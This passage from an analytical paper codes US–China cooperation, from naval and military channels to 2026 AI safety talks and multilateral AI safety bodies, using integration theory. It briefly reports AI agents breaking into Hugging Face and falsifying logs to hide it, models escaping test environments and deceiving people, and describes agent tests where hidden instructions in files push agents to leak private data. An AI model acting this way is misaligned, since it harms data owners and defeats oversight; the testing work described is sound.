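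The equity rule makes this case hard to explain, because Russia received nearly all the money and still left. Schmitter could answer that governments also care about their standing abroad, one of his variables, and that the programme had begun to lower Russia's. That is plausible, but unless somebody can weigh standing against money beforehand, the rule is consistent with both staying and leaving.

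Unlike the benefits of an agreement on how ships behave, though, the results of much of this work did not depend on the programme continuing. For example, ending the programme does not restore warheads that engineers have already dismantled.

### Military channels between the United States and China

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministers signed on 19 January 1998, belongs at the first step. Under the agreement, officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The text, which the Federation of American Scientists (1998) reproduces, leaves disagreements to consultation and lets either side withdraw at three months' notice. Redden and Saunders observe that the meetings resemble the US–Soviet reviews, but that the agreement is vaguer and has none of the detailed rules that American and Soviet captains had to follow.

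The Chinese and American militaries had a forum for preventing collisions and discussing any that occurred, but it failed early. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the Chinese coast, and the Chinese pilot died. Instead of using the forum to discuss the accident, the two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year. Chinese vessels also harassed American survey ships in 2001, 2002 and 2009.

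Redden and Saunders do not think better rules would have helped. All these incidents happened in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and minerals. China regards foreign military surveillance there as illegal and hostile. Its forces deliberately took risks to discourage the surveillance, and its leaders believed they could keep an incident from escalating. The American and Soviet navies had come to see collisions as a shared problem, but the danger was partly useful to China, so it had little reason to reduce it.

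By 2012 the two governments had nevertheless added Defense Consultative Talks, Defense Policy Coordination Talks and a Strategic Security Dialogue. The names of these forums suggest that they took up subjects the maritime meetings did not. If so, this is spill-around, because none of them bound either side to more than attendance. It is not spill-around if higher-ranking officials mostly discussed the same complaints, since only the number of meetings would have grown.

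Contacts became less frequent during the pandemic, according to the Federal Times, though the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) reported that the maritime group met online that December. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. China responded by cutting off the maritime talks and all other military channels, according to Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024). American officials warned for more than a year that the lack of contact made an accidental conflict more likely.

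China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to resume contact when he met President Joe Biden in California in November 2023. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, the two countries' top officers talked in December, the policy talks resumed in January, and the maritime group met in Hawaii in April 2024. The group had last met almost 28 months earlier. It met again in Qingdao that November, as the South China Morning Post reported, and in Shanghai in April 2025. Torre News' *US and China to reopen military hotlines* (2025) reports that the American war secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an agreement in November 2025 to reopen top-level military channels, which suggests that the recovery had been incomplete.

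China apparently suspended the talks in 2022 as a penalty for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it chose a penalty that it expected to hurt the United States more than itself. The suspension was not spillback, because the same forums later came back on much the same terms. It does rule out full encapsulation, since a quarrel over Taiwan stopped talks about the safety of ships and aircraft. It also differs from the boycott of 1965, when France withheld cooperation until its partners met a demand, because the United States could not undo a visit that had already happened.

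If that is right, officials who publicly plead for a channel also show how much losing it would hurt. The line for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could be used the same way.

In 2012, Redden and Saunders thought that China might become more interested in mutual restraint over the next ten to fifteen years, as its navy grew and operated further from home. The Chinese navy was already far larger and more active by 2022, but that did not prevent the suspension. Their prediction could still prove right, because the period they gave runs to 2027.

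### The science agreement, renewed and narrowed

The Science and Technology Agreement is older than the military channels and further from high politics. Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after the United States and China established diplomatic relations. It is a framework under which government agencies make their own arrangements in subjects including agriculture, energy, space, health and the environment (VOA, *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*). *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars* (Zhang, 2024) counts nearly 100 protocols between agencies, which is spill-around on a large scale. Most of the work was data exchange and joint research, so it sits at the third step.

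By 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, many people in Washington, both supporters and critics of the agreement, thought it no longer suited American policy, which now treated China as a strategic competitor. The two governments extended it for six months at a time while they negotiated, and it lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December they signed a protocol renewing it for five years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) gives the starting date as 27 August, so formally there was no gap.

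Accounts from both countries agree that the renewed agreement narrowed the scope of cooperation. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reports from the State Department's announcement that it covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies, which include AI on the American government's list. Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, published in the state-run *Beijing Review*, also writes that the protocol narrowed the scope.

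Safeguards increased, according to The Washington Times (2024), with stronger protection of intellectual property, measures to protect researchers' safety, and new provisions on transparency and data reciprocity. Data reciprocity means that each side should get data from the other on comparable terms.

The most defensible reading is that scope fell while level stayed roughly constant, a combination that has no name in Schmitter's scheme. His retrench pairs less scope with a higher level, which Stumpf describes as more joint deliberation. Most of the new safeguards do the reverse, since they protect each country from the other. Data reciprocity is the best candidate for a rise in level, because it obliges agencies to share data that they used to share as they liked. But since they were already sharing it, the obligation makes the third step firmer and does not take the parties to the fourth.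 A coder with a finer scale could reasonably count that as a rise and choose retrench.

The pressure for change came partly from outside the agreement, since rivalry over technology had grown for reasons unrelated to joint work on crops or earthquakes. But the agreement also produced a grievance. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary that favours renewal, concedes that the agreement has probably benefited China more than the United States. Under the equity rule, a mildly dissatisfied United States should have asked for more cooperation. Instead it asked for fewer areas of cooperation and better protection, as one would expect of a state that fears its partner's gains.

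The agreement survived because the United States would also have lost something by dropping it. China now leads in several fields, so American scientists have more to learn there than they did in 1979. It may also have helped that the framework commits nobody to a particular project. It is less clear how much the agreement still does. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* reports that hardly anyone noticed when the revised text appeared in April 2025, while the State Department was threatening to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively". Such measures can make it difficult for scientists to meet even while the agreement remains in force.

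### Why did some of them hold?

| Arrangement | Highest step | Best label | Under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, from 1972 | Notify | Encapsulation | The reviews of 1980 and 1984 went ahead. |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction in Russia, 1992–2014 | Admit inspection, on the Russian side only | Growth, then spillback | Russia declined to renew it and later ended what was left. |
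| US–China military channels, from 1998 | Talk | Spill-around, with suspensions | Contacts stopped after the 2001 collision and the 2022 Taiwan visit. |
| Science and Technology Agreement, from 1979 | Exchange data | Spill-around, then a loss of scope that Schmitter did not name | It lapsed and returned in narrower form. |

The general state of relations does not explain these differences. The United States and the Soviet Union were probably closer to war in 1983 than the United States and China were in 2022, yet only the American and Soviet navies kept talking. The depth of cooperation does not explain them either. The most intrusive of the four arrangements ended completely, but the least demanding one stopped most often, although it should have been easy to keep.

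A better fit is how evenly the two sides depended on the arrangement. Both the American and the Soviet navy would have suffered if their rules had lapsed. Russia came to need American money less than the United States wanted Russian material under guard, and China cared less about the military channels than the Americans did. The science agreement falls in between. Its benefits were uneven but had begun to shift towards the United States, and the parties renegotiated it. The flood warnings on the invented river were also at risk because the two sides depended on them unevenly.

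One weakness of this explanation is that dependence is much easier to judge once we know who walked away. Redden and Saunders partly avoid this problem because they compared the two navies' exposure in 2012, a decade before China cut the channels, and concluded that China did not yet have enough reason for restraint. They also mention an alternative explanation, that the US–Soviet agreement had precise rules and the US–China one did not. We can't separate the two explanations with these cases, because governments that depend equally on an arrangement are also more likely to write precise rules for it.

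None of the four reached binding joint decisions, and none produced a limit on either side's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles at the same 1972 summit as the naval agreement, but had negotiated them separately since 1969. Cooperative Threat Reduction destroyed many weapons, but it largely helped Russia carry out reductions that arms control treaties already required.

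## What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety since 2023?

The two governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents, and to let only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American officials say the two presidents also agreed at a meeting in November 2026 that humans must take part in major military decisions, but China's published account of the meeting does not include this. Nearly everything agreed so far is on the first of the five steps of commitment, where governments commit only to meet and discuss a subject.

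### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In September 2023 the United States and China set up working groups on finance and the economy, which would report to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. South China Morning Post's *China and US set up finance and economic discussion channels* adds that officials were preparing talks on arms control and AI, while military contacts had hardly recovered. In November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to open government talks on AI, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2023), a Greek report that cites Chinese state media.

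Officials held the talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio, they exchanged views on AI's risks and global governance, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The presidents had already promised the talks at Woodside, so holding them changed neither the scope nor the level of cooperation. Apparently no second round followed.

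Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Donald Trump returned to office. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a position China had never stated before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). The White House announced this in a statement, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that the official Chinese summary echoed it. Both leaders also spoke of developing military AI prudently.

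The Lima statement is a rule of conduct, and the five steps do not cover such rules. It does not require either government to tell the other how its nuclear command works, let alone show it. Spill-around is the best label because cooperation extended to a new subject while the commitment stayed about as loose as before.

### The lull of 2025

The AI talks stopped when Trump took office, though nobody cancelled them. The two governments spent much of 2025 in a trade war, but by the end of the year they were talking regularly again, mostly about trade. In December He Lifeng held a video call with Scott Bessent, Yellen's successor at the Treasury, about carrying out what Trump and Xi had agreed at Busan in South Korea. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) mentions no discussion of AI safety on the call, and it mentions AI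 only in relation to which chips American firms could sell to China.

The presidents may have discussed more than that, but any further discussion produced no known commitment. Asked about AI agreements with China, Trump replied, "we talk about AI quite a bit. We talk about everything quite a bit" (The Zambian Observer, *TRUMP*).

This year is hard to code. The Lima statement still stood and neither side had renounced the talks, but in practice cooperation had fallen below the first step. The United States had changed president and China did not press the matter, so there was no joint decision to classify.

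AI safety returned to the agenda around Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing. Press reports have tied this to alarm over Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The two sides seem to have left Beijing with at most a plan. In September, Bessent was still telling reporters that they had "now formalized" a dialogue.

### Two accounts of the September summit

While preparing Xi's state visit on 20 September, Bessent and He agreed to hold regular AI dialogues and to open what Bessent called an incident line, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Shared protocols were to come later, and Bessent wanted them to cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held the first session of the dialogue during the same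 round of trade talks, which ended on 23 September. Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident line in Washington on 25 September.

Each government then published its own account. Both mention the dialogue, the channel and a further exchange planned for November, so this is the best documented step since Lima. They differ over what the dialogue is about. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders chose "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's remark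 about Xi.

The dispute over the name matters because the name is one of the few clues to what the channel covers. Neither government has published a definition of a reportable incident. "Super intelligence" suggests only the most advanced systems, while "artificial intelligence" could include a faulty traffic controller.

The Chinese account also describes the dialogue as covering the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent later described the dialogue's purpose as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings. Including benefits probably lets China bring up its access to American chips, as its officials did in Geneva.

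The two accounts agree that the channel exists, but both are vague about its rules. The second step of commitment requires each side to tell the other about specified events. Bessent said that either government should be able to alert the other swiftly, but this does not oblige them to do so, and the events are unspecified. The channel therefore stays on the first step until somebody writes down when a government must use it.

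An incident channel would be hard to set up even for governments that trusted each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, because a government can only pass on warnings it has received. They would then have to agree on a threshold and probably hire technical staff. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would start with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would therefore exclude an agent that broke into a website but did no damage, which Triolo's would include.

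### The dialogue's place in the trade talks

The 2024 Geneva meeting was part of a separate dialogue between the two governments, but the new AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry listed the AI agreement among the results of that round, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The same round dealt with tariffs and new councils on trade and investment.

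This arrangement has a practical advantage because trade officials already meet often and can add AI to their agenda. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the September session took place during their eighth round of talks. The Geneva talks were not attached to a regular meeting like this, and they lapsed.

It also puts AI safety in the kind of shifting package of issues that Haas called fragmented issue linkage. The officials who run the AI dialogue are the same ones who would have to suspend trade talks if the two sides fell out over tariffs or rare minerals. When He and Bessent spoke by video on 6 November, three weeks before the next AI session was due, China complained about recent American trade restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does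 not mention AI.

### What Trump and Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. China's September summary did not list model testing among the subjects. An exchange of testing methods might come close to the third step, regularly handing over specified information, but so far it is an American expectation.

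Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC that day that they had agreed it would be good to set at least some minimal limits on AI. Asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. At the summit, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China, and says nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

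Trump may accept a deal between two governments while rejecting a global regulator, so these remarks conflict less than they seem to. None of them concerns military decisions, but Bessent told CNBC, also on 20 November, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He called it one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

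In that interview he described the understanding in at least two ways. One was that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes. The other was that no major military operation should begin without a human. An automatic gun on a warship that shoots down an incoming missile in seconds breaks the first rule because no human takes part. It doesn't break the second, because firing at one missile is hardly a major operation. Militaries would find the second version far easier to accept, but it might also permit an attack in which a general approves the start and software then picks every target.

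### What China published

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The wording presents this as Xi's proposal, whereas the report plainly records an agreement between the two sides to draw up an action plan for their relations.

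Human control of AI in general could be taken to include weapons, so China may have agreed to what Bessent described but preferred to publish something broader. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets the Chinese account as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. Even on that reading, the account contains nothing about military operations.

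The understanding has no agreed text, and it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has published a definition of a "major" action or of human involvement, or described a way of checking compliance. Checking would be difficult anyway, since an outsider watching a missile launch cannot see whether an officer or a program gave the order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. Humans would then still be involved in each decision but have little influence on it.

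In Lima in 2024, both governments put a narrow promise in writing, whereas in 2026 one of them described a much broader promise in a television interview. If publication by both sides counts toward how binding a promise is, scope has increased and commitment has decreased, which fits Schmitter's original definition of "muddle-about".

### The November session and the incident channel

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November and that officials were preparing it within the trade talks. It remains uncertain whether the session took place. If it did, the new dialogue has met twice and so outlasted the one that began in Geneva.

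The channel is no easier to assess. On 17 November, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what the receiving government should do after a warning. Two days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, said the details should follow in the coming days. Neither government had by then said anything that showed the channel was working, and there is no public example of a warning sent through it. A lack of warnings might mean only that nothing serious has happened, but it would be a bad sign if a serious incident crossed the border and one government learned of it from the newspapers.

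### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips. Earlier controls focused on sales to China, so Chinese companies could get round them by renting remote access to chips in data centres abroad. The new interim rule restricts this access and increases scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, which resents this rule more than any other.

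Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. China had strong leverage through its critical mineral exports. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and the wider trade truce runs only until January 2027.

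The rule was one of several steps in that direction. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September, five days after Trump and Xi endorsed the incident channel, the American war secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted only older chips to go to China and would accept selling it none at all.

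CNBC asked Bessent how Washington could agree on limits with China while trying to beat it. He answered that the United States had to keep its lead in the race, but that the understanding on military decisions was a very different matter and had "nothing to do with competition". He also presented the race as a safety measure, because he thought American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against attacks made with Chinese models.

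Bessent is right that the version of the promise he gave last has little to do with competition. It requires only that a human approve the start of a major operation, so both countries can still build any model, buy any chip and automate almost everything that follows. This is the kind of separable task that Haas favoured, but it is separable largely because the promise is so weak. Bessent's stricter version, which would put a human into every decision, would have a good deal to do with competition. Liao says that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. A country that followed the stricter rule would decide more slowly, which would put it at a military disadvantage if the other side cheated.

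Events also give him some support. In 2022 China cut off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. This time it responded to a serious restriction on its AI industry with protests and threats, but Xi still received Trump with unusual warmth, and the AI session apparently stayed on the calendar. This is weak evidence that AI cooperation is insulated from the quarrel over chips, because China had another reason to stay friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing needed Trump to stop further controls, which officials in his own administration were pushing. If that is why China held back, the AI dialogue survived because China needed Trump's help in the trade quarrel, and it could suffer once China no longer needs him.

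### The steps coded

The table codes each step against the one before it. It leaves out the chip rules because the United States imposed them alone.

| Date and place | What happened | Subjects covered | Commitment | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | The presidents agree to open talks. | AI risks in general | Talk | None, as nothing came before |
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials hold the talks. | Unchanged | Talk | None, as this carries out the promise |
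| November 2024, Lima | Both governments say that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. | Nuclear command added | Talk, and a rule of conduct that nobody can check | Spill-around |
| 2025 | The talks lapse. | Unchanged on paper | None in practice, apart from the Lima rule | No joint decision to code |
| May 2026, Beijing | AI safety returns to the agenda. | Unchanged | Informal talk | None, as the plan was not yet formal |
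| September 2026, New York and Washington | The governments open a dialogue and agree on an incident channel. | Incident warnings added | Talk, with notification promised | Spill-around, or spillover if the channel acquires binding rules |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Bessent reports an understanding on military decisions. | Military decisions added, by the American account only | Talk, and a second rule that nobody can check | Spill-around by the American account, no change by the Chinese |

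The September row is the most open to dispute. A coder relying on the governments' announcements would record spillover, because they describe a move from talking to notifying and add a new subject. But the only steps the governments had demonstrably taken were to hold at least one meeting of a dialogue and to plan a telephone line.

### What caused each step?

The AI talks agreed at Woodside cannot be spillover in Haas's sense, because the two governments had no earlier AI cooperation that could have created pressure for them. The talks came out of a general recovery in relations that also produced the economic working groups.

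The Lima statement is a better candidate for spillover because an AI dialogue already existed, but that dialogue does not seem to have produced it. Asia Financial reports that the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to discuss nuclear arms, and official talks had begun and then stalled. A sentence about AI may have been the most Biden could get on nuclear weapons before he left office.

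The evidence points to outside shocks as the cause of the 2026 revival. The reports about Claude Mythos concern a company's model and did not result from the Geneva talks. A more public alarm came by September, after nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what VOA calls a safety exercise, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent brought up the attack in the same interview in which he announced the incident line, and that he blamed OpenAI's management. This shows that the attack was on his mind, but does not prove that it motivated him, let alone He Lifeng.

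Similar evidence comes from the Chinese side. 李 heads technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, 李 writes of models that escape from closed test environments, forge identities and deceive people, and argues that no country can contain such risks alone. 李 nevertheless says the Washington dialogue continues and deepens the one that Biden and Xi agreed on in 2023.

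This claim of continuity is the best argument for an internal cause in September, but it is weak. The new dialogue ran through a different channel, and the Chinese commerce ministry counted its September meeting as the first. If earlier cooperation helped, it was more likely the trade talks, where Bessent and He had an established routine and were already arguing about AI chips. Officials who take on a related subject are behaving much as Haas predicted, but he expected them to gain authority by doing so, and Bessent and He did not.

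### Could Shenzhen be spillover nonetheless?

A defender of Haas can make a reasonable case that the Shenzhen understanding is an example of spillover. Outside shocks, such as commercial AI agents breaking into websites, explain why two governments would want to warn each other of accidents, but not why their presidents would discuss who decides on military operations. On this view, something else must have extended cooperation from accidents to military decisions.

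The Lima promise that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons could have spilled over into conventional operations. If software can start a conventional attack without human approval, it could begin a war that leaves the human with ten minutes to decide and one bad option. The nuclear promise is much more useful if a promise also covers the conventional operations that might precede nuclear use. Haas's argument about steel and railways has the same form.

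Officials of the joint arrangement also visibly took part. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, put human command of the technology on his agenda on 10 November, went to Shenzhen, and ten days after the speech announced a broader version as a major success. Haas expected officials to behave much like this. The new subject is also plainly high politics, which Hoffmann thought technical cooperation would not reach.

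This case is stronger than the one for September, but it lacks direct evidence. Nobody has reported that either president cited Lima as a precedent, or that the dialogue's first session discussed military decisions. Bessent's published list for the protocols included runaway agents and non-state groups, but not armies. The dialogue was also only two months old. As at Lima, the agreement could plausibly have come from nuclear diplomacy instead. Bessent said that the talks in Shenzhen included a robust discussion of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, and News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the same day that a nuclear war must never be fought.

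Even if the argument from Lima is right about the cause, it explains only why the commitment grew in scope, because the commitment did not become tighter. That growth is also uncertain while only the US government reports it. A Chinese statement repeating Bessent's words would remove that doubt, and a session of the dialogue with military decisions on its agenda would make the internal cause much more believable.

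## Do the many international AI safety bodies amount to spill-around?

Since 2023, governments and scientists have also set up at least seven bodies or regular meetings on AI safety that extend beyond the United States and China. None can bind a government. Spill-around, in which cooperation grows in scope while its level of authority stays the same, describes the world's governments as a group fairly well. It describes the United States and China less well, because each belongs to a body that the other has not joined.

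### From Bletchley to Shanghai

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that.

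Two other bodies came out of these summits. At Bletchley, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. At Seoul, several governments promised to connect their AI safety institutes, the public offices that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten members launched a network in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned joint work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

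The United Nations General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments that the panel's findings are supposed to inform. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas from the economy to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Dialogue took place in Geneva a week later. By November its new co-chairs were planning a second, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

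In July 2025, China proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

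Scientists also meet without their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, Chinese and Western researchers agree on joint statements. In their Beijing statement of March 2024, they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

| Body | Founded | Do the United States and China both take part? | What it may decide | State in late 2026 |
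|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | Scientists from both, but no governments | Nothing, it issues joint statements | Unofficial, with a fourth statement in July 2025 |
| AI summits | November 2023 | Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, only China in Paris | Non-binding declarations | Geneva summit due in June 2027 |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | Both named advisers for the first full edition | Nothing, it reviews evidence | Second edition out since February |
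| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Only the United States | Voluntary guidance | First guidance finished, no joint test published since 2025 |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | Two experts from each, though Washington voted against the appointments | Nothing, it assesses evidence | Preliminary report published |
| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Open to both | Nothing binding | First session held, second in preparation |
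| WAICO | July 2026 | Only China | No known power over its members' AI | 29 signatories |

So none of the seven bodies can bind anyone. WAICO comes closest in form because it rests on an agreement between states, but published accounts of that agreement describe aims and a headquarters and mention no power to make rules. Binding law on AI does exist elsewhere, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which binds any state that ratifies it. But that convention is a treaty on human rights and democracy, and China took no part in drafting it.

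### More bodies or more subjects?

The seven bodies cover perhaps four subjects, because some duplicate each other's work: general policy, the state of the evidence, methods of testing, and help for poorer countries that want to use AI. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, for example, do much the same job, and Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Finlay (2026) complains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that such efforts have mostly proceeded in isolation. Four subjects would still be a clear rise, because governments had done very little together on the safety of advanced AI before the Bletchley summit.

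Some of this growth came from within existing cooperation, as Haas would have expected. The summits produced the report and the network. An earlier UN advisory body recommended the panel, as Guterres recalled in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. This is better evidence of internal pressure than anything in the record of the US–China talks. But members of one advisory body proposed another advisory body, and if anyone asked for one with more authority, they did not get it.

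The growth is much smaller for the United States and China as a pair. The two governments meet at the summits and can meet at the UN. On testing methods, the United States works with its allies and a few others, while China is building an organisation that includes Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia. Kenya appears to be the only country in both groups, based on the member list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. A coder who counted bodies would record rapid spill-around between the rivals, even though the two governments handle little together beyond declarations and shared reading.

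### Testing AI agents in nine languages

The network's joint tests are the most concrete work any of the seven bodies has produced. In the November 2024 pilot, members ran one model on two test platforms and, according to NIST, the American standards agency, discussed how differences in method affected the results. An exercise in February 2025 covered languages and cybersecurity. The largest, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which use tools such as email or a file system to carry out tasks, instead of only answering questions.

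*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July exercise. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. China did not, because it has never belonged to the network. The United States belongs to the network but stayed out. It may have started to withdraw earlier, since the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it among the participants in February's language tests either, though it could have joined only the cybersecurity part.

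Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes took tasks from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about phishing and impersonation. They then translated everything from English into eight other languages, which gave 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks the request was openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger. In a third group the request was innocent but careless, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real emails were sent.

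Two models served as agents. The larger one passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46. The smaller one passed between 14 and 35 per cent, with a mean of about 23. An agent passed by refusing a harmful request or completing a harmless one, so it could fail because it couldn't operate a tool, without doing anything dangerous. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed this way.

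The opposite mistake is also possible. On innocent tasks, the Canadian team's agents appeared to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team then found that the agents were worse at using tools in Farsi, so they often began the harmful action but could not finish it. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The institutes also checked whether a model could replace a human in marking such tests. They had two other models judge every run and compared their verdicts with human annotators'. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent, again depending on the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When the judges disagreed with the humans, they were usually too lenient, sometimes because an agent had begun a harmful task and then paused to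 ask a question, which a human counted as partial compliance.

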